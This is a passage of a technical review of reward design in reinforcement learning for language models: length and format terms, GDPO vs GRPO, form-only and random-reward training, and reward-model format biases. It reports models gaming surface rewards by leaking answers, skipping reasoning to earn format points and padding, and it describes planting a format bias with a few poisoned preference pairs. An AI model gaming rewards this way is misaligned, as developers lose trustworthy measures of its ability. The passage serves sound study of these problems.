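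In their next experiments, Liu and colleagues used 40,000 competition problems and two pass-or-fail reward terms, one for a correct answer and one for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct and two smaller models, with 1.5B and 7B parameters, that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's outputs. When the two terms have equal weights, a correct answer that is too long and a wrong answer that is short enough each earn 1 point.

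The 1.5B model reached nearly the full length score within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while its correctness score fell. Correctness then recovered and kept rising under GDPO. It recovered less under GRPO, and after about 400 steps it began to fall again while the longest responses in each batch grew sharply.

On AIME, all three models were less accurate after this training than before. The 4B model's accuracy fell from 63.7% to 54.6% with GRPO and 56.9% with GDPO, and the 7B model's fell from 55.4% to 50.2% and 53.1%, respectively. Accuracy on the other four test sets mostly rose. The share of the 7B model's AIME answers that ran over 4,000 tokens fell from 85.6% to 2.1% with GRPO and 0.2% with GDPO. The length term may not explain all of the lost accuracy, because training also cut every response off at 8,000 tokens and no run rewarded correctness alone.

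Liu and colleagues then tried two ways of prioritizing correctness over length in the 7B model. One kept the weight of correctness at 1 and lowered the weight of length to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. The other conditioned the length term on correctness, so that a short response got the extra point only if its answer was right. They also combined the two.

| Method | Length term | Length weight | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over 4,000 tokens | Average accuracy, five test sets | Average over 4,000 tokens |
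|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% | 54.2% |
| GRPO | Plain | 1 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% | 0.9% |
| GRPO | Plain | 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 68.7% | 0.9% |
| GRPO | Plain | 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 68.8% | 2.1% |
| GRPO | Conditioned | 1 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% | 10.7% |
| GRPO | Conditioned | 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 70.6% | 20.2% |
| GDPO | Plain | 1 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.8% | 0.2% |
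| GDPO | Plain | 0.5 | 53.8% | 0.8% | 68.6% | 0.5% |
| GDPO | Plain | 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% | 69.3% | 1.6% |
| GDPO | Conditioned | 1 | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.4% | 4.9% |
| GDPO | Conditioned | 0.25 | 57.7% | 32.8% | 71.2% | 13.8% |

Lowering the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit, and Liu and colleagues conclude that weights are an unreliable way to set priorities when one term is much easier than the other. This is consistent with GRPO's normalization, which cancels the weight whenever all the answers to a prompt are equally correct. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes the same effect in agents, where normalization turned a small extra reward for each step into advantages of ±5 to ±9.

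The weights had more effect on accuracy. Under GRPO, AIME accuracy rose with every cut in the length weight, from 50.2% to 53.3%. Conditioning at full weight also reached 53.3%, but with 29.2% of answers too long instead of 4.9%. It left GRPO's average accuracy over the five test sets unchanged at 68.3%. A developer using GRPO would have done better to cut the weight to a quarter than to condition the term at full weight.

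Under GDPO, conditioning did raise accuracy, from 53.1% to 57.7% on AIME and by 1.6 points on average, but it also increased the share of AIME answers over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. The trade-off may still be worthwhile, because the original model exceeded the limit on 85.6% of its AIME answers and was less accurate. A developer with a hard token limit could reasonably choose the unconditioned term.

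Answers get longer because the rule counts length only when an answer is correct. A short wrong answer earns no more than a long one, so the model has no incentive to be brief on problems it rarely solves. This may explain why the GRPO model with the conditioned term exceeded the length limit on 29.2% of AIME answers but only 2.7% on MATH, an easier set where it was right 93% of the time.

These accuracy differences are fairly small given the amount of testing. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the 4.6-point gain amounts to less than one and a half problems. Liu and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each problem, which makes each model's score steadier, but they report repeated training runs only for tool calling. The changes in length are much too large to be sampling noise.

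In their last experiment, on programming problems, Liu and colleagues tested the effect of adding another easy term. The 7B model's reward already included the share of test cases passed and a conditioned length term. They added a point for any program that ran without errors, whether or not it solved the problem. Programs with errors became rarer on all four test sets, dropping on CodeContests from 14.1% to 3.9% with GRPO and from 13.2% to 2.5% with GDPO. But the share of test cases passed fell on all four sets with GDPO, by 0.2 to 3.3 points, while it rose on three with GRPO. Because GDPO gives each term an equal share, the new term may have drawn some of the training away from solving the problem.

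### Other researchers' tests of GDPO

Several groups included GDPO in their experiments in 2026. Two of them used it as a baseline for their own newer methods, so they may have had less reason than its inventors to tune it carefully.

*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a replication. It trained the same two sizes of Qwen2.5 on the ToolRL data with the same two terms, but tested on a newer version of BFCL and averaged four evaluations of each model. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tried four sizes of a Qwen programming model. (This Hu is not the one whose R1 replication appeared earlier.) Its reward had seven terms, from format (weight 0.05) to passing every test (weight 0.60).

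| Test | Model | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, tool-calling accuracy | 1.5B | 32.55% | 33.82% |
| | 3B | 36.27% | 35.58% |
| Hu and colleagues, average over four programming tests | 0.5B | 25.96% | 25.95% |
| | 1.5B | 35.59% | 35.40% |
| | 3B | 43.29% | 43.41% |
| | 7B | 47.28% | 48.88% |

GDPO clearly outperformed GRPO in two of the six comparisons, did worse in one and performed about the same in three. Its advantage appears to depend on the task and the model, a weaker result than the consistent lead Liu and colleagues reported.

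The programming results may also depend on whether the weights were applied before or after normalization. In Hu and colleagues' notation, each weight is part of its term. If their version of GDPO also applied the weights before normalizing, normalization removed them, and format counted as much as passing the tests wherever both varied.

In He and colleagues' tool-calling runs with GRPO, correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while the format score stayed near zero and rose only after that. In the mathematics runs, the model maximized the surface term first. Surface terms are therefore not always easier to learn than correctness. In tool calling, the smaller Qwen model started with almost no correct formatting, and correctness was worth up to six times as many points as format.

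Their own method, SAW, changes the weights during training. At each step it sets a term's weight in proportion to the standard deviation of its scores divided by their mean, so a term on which nearly all rollouts score alike counts for less. For a pass-or-fail term with success rate *p*, the ratio is

$$\frac{\text{std}}{\text{mean}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

A task the model solves 10% of the time has a ratio of 3, and a format it gets right half the time has a ratio of 1, so the task gets three quarters of the weight. If no attempt in the batch solves the task, the task's ratio is zero and format gets all the weight. SAW raised tool-calling accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 points for both methods and both model sizes.

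He and colleagues also trained a 1.5B model to summarize Reddit posts, with an LLM judge giving up to 10 points each for quality and conciseness. The total rose from 14.69 before training to 18.20 with GRPO and 18.80 with GDPO. Because the same judge and rubric produced both the rewards and the final scores, the gains could come from better summaries or from summaries that merely suit the judge.

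CorrGRPO, the method Hu and colleagues propose, adds the weighted terms as GRPO does but divides by a number based on the correlations between them instead of the standard deviation of their total. It had the highest average at every model size, with 51.49% for the 7B model. When only format varies within a group, this divisor is 1, so a format weight of 0.05 produces advantages of ±0.025 if half the rollouts are well formatted. This restores the weights' influence, but so would leaving out the standard deviation. Hu and colleagues did not include that version, so the gain may have little to do with the correlations.

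Two smaller reports favour GDPO, both from groups that adopted it for their own training. In *Two is better than one* (2026), a 1.5B model trained with separate normalization held its best accuracy, while one trained on the combined score peaked early and then declined. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports that GDPO worked better than GRPO for an image generator trained on faithfulness to the prompt and human preference.

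*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, is the least favourable report. None of its four attempts at GDPO beat a single reward that counted the extra terms only when the answer was correct. It attributes this to normalizing every term separately, which diluted the correctness signal, as the arithmetic would suggest. The evidence is thin, though, because one run was unstable and another ran out of memory.

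### The weight and shape of a length reward

Hammoud, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025), in *Train Long, Think Short*, also varied the weights on correctness and length, but rewarded responses for being close to a target length. They trained a 7B Qwen model with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and gradually lowered the target from 256 tokens to 87. The reward also had a format term for the reasoning and answer tags.

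Hammoud and colleagues gave correctness a weight of 0.3 and length 0.6 in one run, and swapped the weights in another. The swap quadrupled the weight of correctness relative to length. Accuracy rose from 85.37% to 87.34%, and the average response grew from 92.3 tokens to 93.5. The untrained model scored 83.55% and averaged 258.4 tokens. Hammoud and colleagues conclude that the weights let a developer trade accuracy for efficiency, but the heavier length weight saved only about one token per answer. As in Liu and colleagues' runs, changing the weights affected accuracy more than length.

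They got a larger effect by changing the shape of the length term. Their usual version is a triangle, which rises steadily from zero to its maximum at the target length, then falls back to zero at twice the target. The alternative gives the maximum to any response up to the target length and falls off in the same way beyond it. The table compares the two shapes for a model trained on GSM8K.

| Length reward | GSM8K accuracy | MATH500 accuracy | Average accuracy, five test sets | Average tokens |
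|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 86.2% | 37.4% | 57.9% | 135 |
| Flat up to the target | 84.6% | 30.8% | 55.0% | 94 |

With the flat version, a ten-token answer earns the full length reward even if it is wrong, so a model can stop early on a hard problem without losing any length reward. The triangular version removes this incentive, but it also rewards padding an easy answer until it reaches the target length. Neither version measures whether the extra reasoning is useful.

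The timing of the length pressure also mattered. A model held to 87 tokens from the start scored 82.71% on GSM8K, slightly below the untrained model, while one whose target shrank gradually to 87 scored 86.20% with almost the same number of tokens. Hammoud and colleagues suggest that a model needs a looser limit while it finds a method, before it can learn to shorten it. They tested only one model with short targets, so an agent that writes tens of thousands of tokens might respond differently.

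### Penalties for the form of medical answers

Some developers add surface terms to stop a model from exploiting the rest of the reward. Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, did this for multiple-choice medical questions, where the model had to reason inside one pair of tags and answer inside another. Earlier work had found models that stated the answer in the reasoning section without any reasoning, or put their reasoning outside the tags. The composite reward is

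$$r = 1.0\,r_{\text{answer}} - 0.5\,p_{\text{leak}} - 0.3\,p_{\text{preamble}}$$

The first term is 1 for a correct answer in the correct format, 0 for a wrong answer in the correct format and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The definition does not cover correct answers in the wrong format.

The leak penalty compares the reasoning section with stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". A separate language model turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If the reasoning is too similar to any of the phrases, the similarity becomes the penalty. The preamble penalty is a fixed deduction for writing too many words before the reasoning tag.

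Bin Tarek and Beheshti trained two 3B models on 1,000 questions from MedQA, which is based on medical licensing exams. They tested the models on 200 other MedQA questions and on 200 health questions from MMLU-Pro, which were unlike the training data. They used REINFORCE, an older method that compares each reward with a predicted reward instead of with the rewards of a group of responses. In the table, the violation rate is the share of responses that broke either rule.

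| Model | Training | MedQA accuracy | MedQA violations | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | None | 41% | 3% | 18% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2 | Without the penalties | 41% | 11% | 20% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 | With the penalties | 42% | 6% | 15% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 | None | 10% | 60% | 12% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 | Without the penalties | 34% | 23% | 19% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 | With the penalties | 40% | 5% | 19% | 20% |

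The penalties cut Qwen's violations on both test sets. They also helped Llama on MedQA, but on the unfamiliar questions the Llama model trained with them had the lowest accuracy and the most violations. The accuracy differences are weak evidence either way, because with 200 questions the standard error of a score near 40% is about 3.5 points. Even Qwen's rise from 34% to 40% could be chance.

The violation rate is based on the same rules as the penalties, so a drop shows that the model learned to satisfy the rules, but not that its reasoning improved. The leak rule compares a whole section with a short phrase, so a model could probably pass it by surrounding the answer with unrelated medical text. In a further test that varied the cutoffs, without the penalties, the leak rule flagged at most 1% of responses and the preamble rule flagged 13%. Nearly all of the improvement in that test came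 from the simpler preamble rule.

Bin Tarek and Beheshti also asked 15 people to compare responses from the Llama model trained with the composite reward with responses from the untrained model. The participants generally preferred the trained model's responses, but that may be due to the training in general and not to the penalties. Ratings from two LLM judges do not show which explanation is right either, since the judges' scores for reward hacking had a correlation of zero.

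### Removing a language or format reward

Researchers can also train with and without a surface term to learn whether it is worth including. DeepSeek tested its language consistency reward this way, but *DeepSeek-R1* presents the results as curves and doesn't give a number for the slight drop in coding performance.

*Think Natively* (2025) reports a clearer version of the same trade-off. Its 1.5B model learned to reason in several languages from a reward that included a language-consistency term. When the researchers removed that term, accuracy rose, but the model answered every question in English. This is an improvement if only accuracy counts, but people who asked in another language would probably disagree. The surface term rewards part of what the user wanted that the task term does not measure.

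In the test closest to real agent work, by contrast, the surface-form term improved the task score itself. *DeepDive* (2025) describes a search agent trained with and without a strict format reward and tested on 266 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches. Accuracy stayed near 8% throughout training without the reward, but climbed steadily and stayed about 2 points higher with it. The gap is only about five questions, but it persisted across checks every 40 steps from step 40 to step 240. A separate penalty for redundant searches cut tool calls by about 14% and raised accuracy late in training. A format reward may improve the work of an agent that must issue many valid calls in a row, because one malformed call can derail everything that follows.

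## Training experiments that reward form alone

Researchers can find out what a model learns from a surface term by training it on that term alone. Any gain in accuracy then comes without the model learning which answers are right. In one set of runs, a format reward improved accuracy nearly as much as a reward for correct answers, but in another it reduced accuracy to almost zero.

### Format and length without gold answers

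In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Qwen model specialized in mathematics. Their baseline reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The format reward was 1 if a program found valid mathematics in the response's answer box and 0 otherwise. A box that was empty or contained an unclosed bracket earned 0. The program did not take the question into account, so a boxed 7 earned the full format reward on every problem.

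A third reward added a length term. If *x* is the response's length as a share of the maximum, and *p* is the preferred share, which they set to 0.5 by default, the term is

$$r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \left(1 - \dfrac{x}{p}\right)^2 & \text{if } x \le p \\[2ex] 1 - 2\left(\dfrac{x-p}{1-p}\right)^2 & \text{if } x > p \end{cases}$$

The length term rises from 0 for an empty response to 1 at half the maximum length, then falls to −1 at the maximum. A well-formatted response earns 1 plus this term, and a badly formatted one earns at most 0.

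Each reward had two training runs, one on 17,000 problems from the DeepScaleR collection and one on 7,500 problems from MATH. The table shows accuracy on three sets of competition problems.

| Training problems | Test | Untrained | Correct answer | Format | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 26.7% | 26.7% | 33.3% |
| | MATH-500 | 50.8% | 74.6% | 72.6% | 76.8% |
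| | AMC 2023 | 42.2% | 57.8% | 55.4% | 60.2% |
| | Average | 36.6% | 53.0% | 51.6% | 56.8% |
| MATH | AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 26.7% | 26.7% | 40.0% |
| | MATH-500 | 50.8% | 73.0% | 72.8% | 73.0% |
| | AMC 2023 | 42.2% | 56.6% | 53.0% | 54.2% |
| | Average | 36.6% | 52.1% | 50.8% | 55.7% |

Rewarding format alone produced more than 91% of the average gain from rewarding correct answers on both training sets. The two rewards did equally well for the first 15 steps, which brought over 85% of the total improvement. After that, the model trained only on format barely improved, even after 100 steps.

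Adding a length term to the format reward took the model past the one trained on correct answers, but with the MATH training set, this lead comes entirely from AIME, where it solved 12 of 30 problems (40.0%) instead of 8 (26.7%). The two models tied on MATH-500, and the format-and-length model did worse on AMC. Xin and colleagues also did not add the same length term to the correctness reward, so the comparison can't show that gold answers are unnecessary. It may only show that this model benefits from writing more. They did try a correctness reward with a length bonus that kept rising up to the length limit, but by step 54, 52.9% of the model's responses exceeded that limit.

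### A collapse in a smaller model

A small public experiment in 2026 had the opposite result. Its author trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a much smaller general-purpose model, on 100 GSM8K problems and rewarded it only for putting an answer inside tags. The share of responses with the tags rose from 43.8% to 96.8% within 20 steps and later reached 100%. Accuracy fell from 22.8% to 6.0% over the same 20 steps and ended at 2.5%. When the author combined the format reward with an accuracy reward, both tag use and accuracy rose.

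According to the author, once every response has the tags, all the advantages are zero and nothing keeps accuracy from falling. This explains why accuracy didn't recover, but most of the drop came before the format score reached its maximum. If the model had only added tags to its usual answers, accuracy should have stayed near 24%, which is about the share of the starting model's tagged answers that were right. The model may instead have learned to skip the working and write any number in tags, which is the quickest way to earn the reward.

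This was a single run, so it can't show how often such a collapse happens. The author also measured accuracy by taking the last number in each response as the answer, which worked well on ordinary responses but might pick out the wrong number when a model's writing had changed this much.

### What the starting model could already do

Xin and colleagues think that format training helped because their model already knew the mathematics. They sampled 64 responses to each problem and counted a problem as solved if any response was right. By this measure, the untrained model and the format-only model each solved 94.0% of MATH-500, and the model trained on correct answers solved 94.4%. Training mostly made the model more likely to give answers it could already reach. Xin and colleagues expect little gain from their method if the starting model is weak.

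In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7B model on the DeepScaleR problems. Their format reward required only a non-empty box, and they also tested some rewards that were deliberately useless or wrong. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500. The table gives the gains after 300 steps.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
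| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| A non-empty box | 13.8 points |

In Shao and colleagues' experiment, rewarding format alone produced less than half the gain that rewarding correct answers did. In Xin and colleagues' experiment, the share was about 92% on the same test. Much of the difference may come from when the researchers measured. Shao and colleagues' format-only model scored 71.4% at step 150, close to the 72.6% that Xin and colleagues report, but fell to about 63% by step 300. Training on form alone may therefore help at first and do harm later, although the looser format rule may also have contributed.

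The gains depended heavily on the model's habit of writing Python code in its responses. Before training, 65% of responses included code, although the model could not run it and had to guess the output. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. The format reward raised the share with code to around 90% within about 15 steps. When Shao and colleagues gave the format reward only to responses without the word "python", accuracy stopped improving. A reward for correct answers still improved accuracy under the same restriction. Starting each response with a sentence proposing to use Python raised the untrained model's accuracy to 64.4%, slightly more than 300 steps of format training did.

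Other models had no such habit to bring out. The format reward did little for OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and rewards unrelated to correctness generally helped Llama models little or made them worse. A version of OLMo2 with further training used code in 98% of its responses but was more accurate without it. The format reward alone lowered this model's accuracy, but combining it with the ban on Python raised accuracy by 8.9 points. GRPO reinforces whole responses, so a format reward also reinforces whatever else the well-formatted responses have in common.

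This could also explain the collapse of the small model. Its developers had already trained it to follow instructions, so it may have had less unused ability to bring out and more existing ability to lose. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), a reply to Shao and colleagues, reports only marginal gains from the same training on the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. However, the small model also differed in size, task and prompt, and no one has varied these one at a time.

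### Why a coin toss can improve accuracy

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, the rule that limits how far GRPO can change the model in one update. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, a positive advantage no longer pushes it up, but a negative one can still push it down. A token with a probability of 2% reaches this limit at 2.4%, but one at 85% would have to reach 102%, so the limit never applies to it. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does often, which for this model included reasoning in Python. Without clipping, random rewards gave no reliable gain, although some runs improved by chance.

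Later papers dispute this account. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy, or how widely it spreads probability over possible tokens. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, describes a related objection that the clipping effect is too small to carry a learning signal and that strong models from other families also improve.

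Memorization is another possible explanation. According to the same review, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each problem's text, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* replies that its own training problems do not appear in the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, but the model could still have memorized the test problems.

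*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the prompt matters even when the reward carries no information. When an OLMo-2 model was trained with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, its accuracy differed sharply depending on whether the prompt included an instruction to solve a math problem. The same was true of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The instruction seems to elicit useful behavior, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

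*Checking the Checkers* describes the dispute as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues themselves warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect any improvement in ability.

### Right answers that the grader could not read

Some of the gain may come from the model learning to put its answers where the grading program checks for them, which raises its score even if the answers are no better.

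Xin and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much format training raises accuracy by making answers readable to the grader. In a separate test on MATH-500, with 64 responses to each problem, format training raised accuracy from 61.7% to 70.1% and the share of well-formatted responses from 87.3% to 96.3%. If the grader gave no credit for badly formatted answers, the untrained model was right in 70.7% of its well-formatted responses, and the trained model in 72.8%. About 6 of the 8.4 points gained would then come from having more readable answers. After training with a reward for correct answers, the model was right in 77.9% of its well-formatted responses, so that reward improved the answers themselves more than format training did.

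In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured this effect by grading the same responses twice, first with answer-reading programs copied from public code and then with a program that also accepted answers stated in ordinary text. Lyu tested four published 7B models that had learned from correct mathematical answers, and the models they started from, on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics. In one example, the starting model wrote "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and the trained model put B in a box. A program that read only boxes marked the first response wrong.

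Across the four pairs, the public programs measured an average gain of 22.5 points, but the more flexible one measured only 4.0, so 82% of the apparent gain came from format. The estimate was 77% when LLMs read the responses without being told which model wrote them. In a 32B pair that used another training method, the share was only about 2%, because the untrained model already boxed its answers when asked.

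Lyu's result explains less about the mathematics scores. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, at least 96% of the readable answers were in boxes both before and after training, so the choice of program hardly mattered. The prompt may matter more there. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B does better without its chat template, the standard text that surrounds a question. Training mostly brought the model up to the accuracy it already had without the template. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu had similarly argued that Shao and colleagues' paper and several others underestimated the models' accuracy before training.

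The 0.5B experiment also compared three methods of reading the final answer from a response. An LLM judge identified the final answer in 500 responses, and an F1 score measured how well each method matched the judge's verdicts. The experiment then trained a separate model with each method as the accuracy reward. The table shows results on 50 new problems, where the model always chose its most likely next token, and from the sampled responses used to monitor training.

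| Method used as the reward | Match with judge (F1) | Accuracy, most likely tokens | Accuracy, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | | 46% | 26.5% |
| Correct number anywhere in the response | 0.81 | 46% | 34.3% |
| Last number in the response | 0.94 | 32% | 32.5% |
| Number inside the answer tags | 0.47 | 48% | 28.2% |

The most faithful method produced the worst model on the 50 new problems, but that model differed from the untrained one by only seven problems in a single run. With sampled responses, the same model came second and beat the untrained one by 6 points. This is a reason to test a grader as a reward as well as a measure, but it doesn't show that accurate graders make poor rewards.

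The accuracy of the model trained on tagged answers rose from 10% to 27% when the author counted just the answers in tags, but only from 26.5% to 28.2% when the author took the last number in each response as the answer. Most of the apparent improvement came from the model using the tags more often.

### A form-only run as a control

A developer can use a form-only run as a control for a combined reward. The control has the same starting model, prompts, number of steps and surface terms, but no task term. If accuracy starts at *a*₀ and reaches *a*_form in the control and *a*_full with the whole reward, the share of the gain that needed no information about correct answers is

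$$\frac{a_{\text{form}} - a_0}{a_{\text{full}} - a_0}$$

If the correct-answer run is treated as the full reward, the share of the full reward's gain on MATH-500 that form alone produced was about 0.92 for Xin and colleagues with DeepScaleR, and 0.47 for Shao and colleagues at step 300. When the share is high, most of the improvement is weak evidence for the task term, even if users benefit from it. The rest of the improvement can't be credited to the task term alone, because the terms can affect each other. In the 0.5B experiment, the share is negative because form alone lowered accuracy by about 20 points, while the combined reward raised it by about 7.

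The control should also include a run with random rewards. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, random rewards produced a larger gain than the format reward, so the format gain isn't evidence that rewarding format taught the model anything useful. They recommend comparing new methods with both format and random rewards, on several model families. Results also depend on the test set. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, their rewards without gold answers changed the 7B model's accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and rewarding correct answers did clearly better.

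If rewarding form alone greatly improves an agent, the gain may instead mean that the agent learned a necessary skill from the surface term, as it did with Song and colleagues' search reward.

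## Tests of reward models on edited text

A form-only run can separate form from the task when form has its own term in the reward. But a reward model or an LLM judge gives a single score, and a developer can't switch off the part that comes from headings or length. Comparing the scores of formatted and plain answers doesn't isolate that part either, because the formatted answers may also have better content. Researchers therefore change the form of an answer, keep its content, and measure how much the score changes.

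### The deletion price

Markdown, the notation that chatbots use for headings, bold text and lists, suits this test because a program can remove the symbols without touching a word. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, define the price of a feature *k* under a reward model as

$$p_k = \text{mean}\left[\,\text{score}(y) - \text{score}(y \text{ without } k)\,\right]$$

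Here *y* is a response, and "*y* without *k*" is the same response with only that feature removed. The scores are in standard deviations, and the mean covers many responses. This average drop is the feature's deletion price. (This Wang is not the one whose survey defined the proxy gap.)

Wang and colleagues tested a small reward model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 3,000 preference pairs. They used 18,537 responses from policies trained against it. The responses contained about 16 headers and bold phrases on average, and about as many list markers. As a gold reward, they averaged the scores of two larger reward models.

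| What they removed | Drop in the reward model's score | Drop in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold | 0.174 | 0.313 |
| List markers | 0.028 | 0.044 |
| Both | 0.485 | 0.216 |

The score drops from removing each feature alone add up to 0.202, but removing both lowers the score by 0.485, or 2.4 times as much. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 to any answer that looks organized, and either headers or lists are enough to earn it. If an answer has both, removing only one doesn't change the score, so a developer who tested one feature at a time would find no preference.

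Wang and colleagues express this with an interaction term. If *f*_a and *f*_b are the amounts of the two features, the part of the score that depends on them is

$$p_a f_a + p_b f_b + h_{ab} f_a f_b$$

Removing feature *a* loses the first and last parts, removing *b* loses the last two, and removing both loses all three. The two single drops therefore count the last part twice and the joint drop counts it once. Subtracting gives

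$$h_{ab} f_a f_b = 0.174 + 0.028 - 0.485 = -0.283$$

The negative sign means that each feature adds less to the score when the other is present. Headers and bold add 0.174 to the score of a response that already has list markers, but they would add 0.485 − 0.028 = 0.457 to the fully stripped version. A policy that starts out writing plain prose could therefore gain far more from its first headings than a test on heavily formatted responses would show.

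Single deletions are also misleading about whether the reward model gives too much credit for formatting. When only headers and bold are removed, it appears to give them less credit than the gold reward does (0.174 against 0.313). When all formatting is removed, it gives 0.269 more credit than the gold reward does.

When Wang and colleagues removed both features, they also merged the lines of each list into a paragraph, whereas removing only the markers left every item on its own line. Some of the 0.283 may therefore be due to the lost line breaks. Removing both kinds of markup but keeping the line breaks would separate the two effects. The warning about single deletions applies either way, because the reward model may still reward lines that look like a list.

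Deleting a feature can also damage the text. The gold reward fell more when only headers and bold were removed than when all formatting was, perhaps because a half-formatted answer reads worse than a plain paragraph. The drop in reward after a deletion may therefore reflect damage to the text as well as a preference for the deleted feature. Deletion also can't isolate the effect of length, because shortening an answer removes some of its words.

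### Which formats raise scores

In *From Lists to Emojis* (ACL 2025), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tested seven reward models and judges on six formats. (This Zhang did not write the survey of R1 replications.) For each format, they collected 200 responses that contained it, removed it from a copy of each, and counted how often each model or judge preferred the original. Ties counted as half a win, so a model that ignores the format should score about 50%. The table shows five of the seven. "Affirmative" means an opening such as "Sure".

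| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (judge) | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| Skywork-Critic (judge) | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias-RM | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 62.0% | 30.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% | 28.5% |

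Both judges favoured every format. The reward models agreed only on bold. FsfairX preferred the version without emojis 85% of the time, which is equally a preference about surface form. ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately, showed almost no preference on lists or emojis but chose bold text almost every time.

OffsetBias-RM is a version of FsfairX that other researchers had retrained to remove several biases, but not its preferences for bold text and lists. Its preference for bold fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, while its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. Retraining a model to remove some biases can therefore change others, so developers need to test for those again.

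A win rate shows which version of a text a reward model prefers, but not by how much. If a model added a thousandth of a point for bold, the bold version would win nearly every pair of otherwise identical texts, but bold would almost never outweigh a difference in content. The change in score when a feature such as bold is deleted measures the size of the preference, and a developer can compare it with the score differences between good and bad answers.

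Formatting can outweigh content, at least when two answers are close in quality. Zhang and colleagues show two examples in which GPT-4 ranked answer B above answer A, then reversed the ranking once A had extra formatting. In one, both answers gave the correct length of a building's shadow, and B was better only in its more rigorous notation. The examples don't show how often such reversals happen.

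The preference may come partly from people. In 50,000 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two chatbots' answers, bold text appeared in 7.6% of the preferred answers and 4.5% of the others. When GPT-4 chose between answers on the AlpacaEval benchmark, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. But these answers weren't edited to differ only in bold text, so the ones that had it may have been better in other ways.

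### Planting a bias and exploiting it

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much biased data a reward model needs to acquire a format preference. They removed every pair containing bold text or lists from a preference dataset, then added a small number of pairs that differed only in format, with the formatted version marked as preferred. When list pairs made up 0.14% of the data, about 100 pairs at most, the win rate for lists rose from 51% to 71.5%. At 0.7%, it reached 77.5%. The win rate for bold text rose less at 0.14%, from 57.5% to 61%, but reached 88% at 0.7%.

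The filtering probably made the bias easier to introduce, since the added pairs were the only training data that contained lists. The same number of biased pairs might have less effect in an ordinary dataset, where some answers with lists lose. However, filtering did not fully prevent bias, since the model trained without any bold text still slightly preferred it.

A developer can exploit such a bias without training the policy. Best-of-*n* sampling generates *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If all responses are equally good, a fifth of them contain bold text, and the reward model always prefers bold, the one kept from eight will contain bold 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸). Zhang and colleagues report that best-of-*n* sampling exploits format biases in practice too.

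Zhang and colleagues trained a policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response in a pair more likely and the other less likely. They sampled five responses to each prompt, used the reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained on those pairs. The policy already used bold text and lists often, and it used more of both after training with any of their reward models, including the one whose data had contained neither.

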